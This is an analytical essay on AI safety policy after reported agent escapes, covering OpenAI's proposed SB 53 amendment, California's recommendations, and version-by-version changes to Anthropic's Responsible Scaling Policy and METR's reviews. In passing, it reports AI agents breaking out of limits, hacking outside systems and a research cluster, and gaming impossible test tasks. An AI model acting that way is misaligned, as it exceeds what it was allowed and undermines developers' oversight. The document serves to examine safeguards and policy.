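Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made the first demands. On 25 July he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 3 August he called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own request 18 days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

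OpenAI instead wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes this request and a second one, for stronger security to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls. Neither quoted request mentions reporting. If legislators had adopted only these two, a developer could have met the requirements by monitoring for an escape like July's without reporting it to the state.

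The word "could" makes the proposal broader than the existing definition in one respect, because it covers an attack that fails or hurts nobody. The proposal is otherwise narrow. It clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, but not the July incident in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, because the cluster was not a third party's system. It also would not cover the takeover of a dormant German wiki, because the agents apparently stole no confidential information, or the September incident in which an agent questioned an outside chatbot, probably without stealing any either. Monitoring for the defined conduct might still have detected some of these events.

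OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It had a good argument for looking beyond its own models, since Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes and OpenAI expected other developers, including those of open models, to reach comparable abilities soon. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. OpenAI hoped that compatible state laws would become the template for that law.

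Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the request for more regulation could also protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said the request "pushes more costs on the developers of models", especially small and new ones, which would need more staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI had itself warned of compliance costs for small firms in an August 2025 letter to Newsom that argued for lighter state rules (OpenAI, 2025). The letter also asked him to imagine the Space Race if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry.

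Kimura's objection depends on whom the new duty would cover. If the monitoring duty had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's duty to publish a framework, it would exempt start-ups but apply to OpenAI's large rivals. A 20% overhead would be hardest on the rivals with the least spare computing capacity. OpenAI had announced its own monitoring three days before it asked California to require monitoring of everyone, so the duty would have added little to its existing overhead.

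That is a reason to examine the wording, but not to reject the rule. A duty that matches what one company already does would at least prevent that company from quietly stopping. Kimura himself accepted that the request could give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, found the company's claim to have supported the bill "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers.

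### California's recommendations

The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November go well beyond OpenAI's request. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting each write its own. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The state would also require more incident reporting and verified procedures for shutting down models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

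These proposals more directly address the gap that the July incident exposed, but they introduce new vague terms. "Emergency" needs a definition that officials can apply in minutes, and somebody has to decide who may declare one. "Immediate" would be easier to specify. OpenAI has already published a time of 35 seconds for its research models, so legislators could ask every developer to meet a set time limit or explain why it can't.

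The last proposal would let California cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Taken literally, that definition would exclude nearly everything developers do now, because people still direct and review the work. A company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each step. A usable limit would have to be based on something else, such as the share of research decisions a model makes or how much it speeds up research.

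Some of the recommendations resemble an earlier proposal for licensed private bodies from Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts advising the state. California can adopt the recommendations only by passing new laws, and legislators may change them as much as they changed SB 53.

### When an accident changes policy

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when a recognised problem, a proposal that is ready to adopt, and favourable politics come together. An accident can draw attention to the problem, but it rarely leads to a new policy on its own. The opportunity passes quickly, so people who already have a proposal usually do better than those who start writing one afterwards.

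Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied "focusing events" such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He used the term for sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. These events had more effect where an organised group of specialists was ready to press for change, as with earthquakes, than where there was hardly any such group, as with hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 helped end a deadlock in Congress that had lasted more than a decade, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990.

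Kingdon's account fits what happened in California. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on verifiers and auditors, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators had been working on both bills since 2025, so the incident cannot have prompted them, though it may have made them easier to pass. OpenAI requested an amendment to SB 53 in a LinkedIn post during the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass one. In November, wider incident reporting was still only a recommendation.

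The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's definition less well in one respect. OpenAI held most of the evidence about its agents and decided when to release it, whereas after an earthquake everyone can see the damage and no single company controls the evidence. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five days after asking California for the amendment. METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. Legislators who received the request therefore could not yet compare its wording with a full account of what had happened.

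### Better facts, or rules for the last accident

On one view, incidents provide the facts needed to write specific rules, and OpenAI's investigation supports this. In the test behind the breach, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. People had worried about cheating on tests for years, but they could not have known how concentrated the problem would be. These figures support a specific requirement to train models to stop when a task looks impossible and to monitor them closely when it does. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

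Regulators learned from personal data breaches and bank failures in much the same way, though they had hundreds of cases to compare. Frontier developers have had only a few serious escapes, which makes the opposite view, that people write rules to prevent the last accident, more plausible. Most of the new measures concern agents that reach the internet and attack computers. They would do little about a model that gives a user dangerous advice in biology, for example, and 20% more computing does not prove that a developer is safer in general.

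If this view is right, the rules will also suit whoever writes the first draft. After its August request, OpenAI published guidelines for training in September and proposals on cybersecurity in October, citing its own investigations as the reason for industry-wide rules (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). At the end of November, it offered a "starting point" for shared standards (*People must remain in control of the future*). OpenAI's experience makes these drafts worth reading, but rivals and outside researchers have to start from its wording.

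The evidence so far supports the first view for OpenAI's internal practices and the second for its proposed amendment. The monitoring rules drew on detailed knowledge of the failure, and in September they caught an escape by a different route. The amendment was written so closely around the July break-in that it would not have covered several related events from the same year.

Drafters can check for this before they adopt a rule by applying the proposed wording to every similar incident on record, including those at other companies, and to a few hypothetical near misses. For SB 53, that would mean the July break-in, the escapes that Anthropic and Meta reported, the German wiki, the September chatbot messages, and an invented case in which an agent copies its own weights but harms nobody. If the wording covers only the break-in, legislators should replace the description of the attack with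 a description of the failure, such as an agent getting outside the limits its developer set. They could also ask the company that was attacked to comment on the draft, since Delangue had asked for mandatory disclosure before OpenAI asked for monitoring.

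## Comparing versions to see whether a commitment got stronger or weaker

Companies revise their safety policies far more often than accidents force them to, and they usually write the summary of changes themselves. A reader can check that summary by comparing the old and new texts.

A reader can pair each clause in the old version with whatever replaced it and list the clauses that have no replacement. Some companies publish a redline, which shows every insertion and deletion. Anthropic did so for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it lists none for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so readers have to pair those clauses by hand.

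The next step is to mark each pair for scope and force. Scope is the range of cases a clause covers, and force is how tightly it binds the company in those cases. "We will delay any model that reaches the threshold" becomes narrower in scope if "any model" turns into "any public model", and softer in force if "will" turns into "may". Separate marks are useful because a company can make a clause firmer while making it cover fewer cases.

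The significance of a change also depends on how close the company was to having to act on the clause. A company that raises a threshold two years before any model could reach it may simply have learned more. The company would need a much better reason to make the same change a week before a launch. It also helps to know who approved the change and what reason they gave, and to compare that reason with the text. In April 2026 Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as minor on its website, but wrote in the policy's changelog that one of them involved "some substantive changes".

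Anthropic's policy is good to practise on because it has had nine versions since September 2023. Secondary accounts disagree about the version numbers, so the dates here come from Anthropic's own pages, mainly the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, which took effect on 8 July.

| Version | What changed | Mark | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Softer | After Anthropic missed the old interval by three days |
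| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Narrower | Eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause depends on what rivals do | Narrower and softer | Two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out a research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust can demand outside review of risk reports | Firmer | Six months before Anthropic decided it had met its research threshold |
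| 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold excludes AI gains that only offset a slowdown | Narrower | Four months before that decision |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

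### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided what was acceptable, and a clause let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without any, but it was still supposed to stop when it could not show that its safeguards were good enough.

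Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required it to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then contain the risk at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.

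Neither clause covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely and most dangerous case. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The later versions replace version 2.2's default of stopping with a default of continuing unless Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors.

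Version 3.1 added a sentence confirming that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. A company can always do that, so the sentence creates no duty.

Some of the procedural requirements did become firmer. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These new duties mostly govern how Anthropic explains and approves what it does, whereas the old promise limited what it could do.

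### Security for model weights

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard for protecting model weights. In version 2.2, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers this standard had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

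Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster would most likely involve many people using an unguarded model, which they would get more easily through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This is plausible, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, when it launched Claude Opus 4, and by then the standard no longer covered the people best placed to take the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard under the old footnote.

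Version 3 has two columns of safeguards for each threshold, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest of RAND's five levels. It also recommends that developers make sure malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, gain little help in causing a catastrophe. Version 3 therefore covers the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025 again, but in the column that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In its own column, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, which may eventually produce excellent security but don't guarantee any level of protection now.

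### Goals with dates and tests

Anthropic moved much of the detail into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0. The company calls the entries public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade itself on them openly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of each goal, which makes the goals unusually easy to track.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result |
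|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Begin one to three security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety checks | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |

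The goal on jailbreaks had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons, and it set out to build its own method that would match or beat all of them combined. It would judge this by whether the method's findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It then ran an automated system on eight questions from its bounty programme, against three generations of filters. In these 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

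This is a strong result, and anyone who reads the February wording can see roughly how Anthropic reached its verdict. But the reported comparison covers only filters for biological weapons, although the goal included chemical ones. Taking the best human entry for each question is a fair measure of what the group achieved, but it leaves out how many different weaknesses people found. Anthropic also did the judging itself and had promised to give a fuller account later. Finally, the goal concerns how well Anthropic can attack its own filters. Better attacks should lead to better filters, but confirming this would require measuring the filters themselves.

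Anthropic relaxed other goals more readily. One of its two security projects was a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including physical controls. In May it moved the date for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had not focused on physical controls.

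The outcome of the alignment goal is less clear. Anthropic had planned regular checks of its training data against the constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It stopped running them routinely because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and continuing may well have wasted effort. It tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but acknowledged doing so "not as extensively as we had intended". It kept its promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new one. The alignment entry now has no target date, although the policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the things Anthropic will do once AI automates research.

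### How the research threshold moved

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0 and split it into two in version 2.1. A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up progress.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for models this capable even if they stayed under the threshold. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single, higher one. Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible"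 to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which is what the lower one had been.

A developer meets the current threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress with an example. If a company triples its computing and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, it makes a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled when the company achieves that in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because twice the research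 effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

Version 3.4 added a further limit on when the threshold is met. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved Anthropic's progress, but AI systems doing research made up the loss. AI would be doubling the pace relative to the pace without it, but the overall pace would not change, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Its reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may remain steady. This aim is coherent, but it means that AI could take over a large share of the research without triggering the policy.

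The phrase "observe or expect" makes the threshold's definition broader, because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast of the doubling as well as an observed one.

### The decision of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the paragraph about the threshold in Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website that the company had met the threshold.

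A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card's statement concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But the difference affects what Anthropic has to do, because its firmest duties apply to "highly capable" models, and it could argue that it doesn't have one yet. Those duties are to delay in the two situations and to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

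Some of the planned safeguards are also due after the trigger. In its Roadmap, Anthropic had said it was plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up research "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. By 1 January 2027, 52 days after the filing, it aims to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to check them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The target for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027.

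### What METR could see and could not publish

Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and had published an updated review to go with the original.

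In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is about 2, but a reader of the public version could have taken the factor to be 1.3.

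METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. So the public wording was probably correct that the models had not crossed the threshold, but misleading about how close they were to it.

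METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of the models. They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when they included models from all developers. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

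METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's, but the interval shows a problem with any threshold at exactly 2. The interval extends well below and well above 2, so even an evaluator with months of access could not tell from this measurement which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Someone has to decide in advance how to treat an uncertain result. Anthropic resolved the uncertainty in favour of caution in November, but in the other direction in its public wording in August.

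Anthropic also "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern for a study of dangerous acceleration. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The omitted evidence included forecasts for future models, as Zinner points out, and the November decision rests on forecasts. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic expects its progress to double, but not when, by how much or on what grounds.

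### Amodei's defence and the critics' case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes in October in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed the new policy among Anthropic's failings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei considered the changes necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as using strict biology filters and supporting a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

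The fuller argument is the usual one for competitor clauses: a company that stops alone achieves little and loses its influence over the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this influence a "race to the top". He argues that competitors copy Anthropic's good practices when those practices help it hire people, and that this works best when Anthropic is at the frontier. He thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants laws to slow the whole field. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no clause in its policy had required this.

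Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence for another part of the defence. Holden Karnofsky had said that the old promise created pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent. With that promise gone, Anthropic declared its threshold met based on expectations alone, before observed results would have forced it to. It is hard to be sure that it would have done so if the declaration had meant halting its research.

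Critics can use the same fact to argue the opposite, because a declaration is easy to make when little follows from it. They also have a strong argument about timing. Anthropic justified the new structure by the danger of pausing while others race ahead, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". The old competitor clause already allowed for that situation. So Anthropic gave up the general promise before it needed the exception, and in the same month that it reported trouble ruling out that a model had reached its lower research threshold. Competition wasn't new either, since several companies were already building frontier models in 2023.

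A promise to pause also matters most when keeping it is expensive. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing would stop funding a company whose promises cut into their returns. If Hermle and Leicht are right, the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders hardly matters, and neither does a six-week delay that those leaders chose and could have ended at any time.

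Gallagher accepts that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is close to Amodei's view, and both want binding rules for everyone. They disagree about what a company owes the public until those rules exist. The text favours the critics on that question, because version 3.4 restricts Anthropic's conduct less than version 2.2 did. But version 3.4 also gives outsiders more to examine. METR could criticise the August report in such detail partly because Anthropic had shared the private version.

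### How added detail can weaken a promise

Newer versions are usually longer and more exact, which makes them look stronger. Several kinds of detail have the opposite effect.

- **A number with a narrow scope.** "At least 200" employees must now see each Risk Report without redactions, which sounds more exact than the old rule but replaced a promise to show it to all staff with regular clearance.
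- **A measurable stand-in for the real aim.** A company can beat every bounty hunter at finding jailbreaks and still not know how many attackers its filters stop, just as xAI's limit on one test of lying did not make its models honest in general.
- **A redefinition just before the trigger.** Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard.
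- **A deadline for starting.** Anthropic met its first goal on advanced security by choosing two projects and beginning work on them.
- **An exact requirement for somebody else.** The most definite security level in version 3.4 is a recommendation to the whole industry.
- **A longer interval after a missed deadline.** When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it doubled the time allowed, arguing that rushed tests were worse ones.
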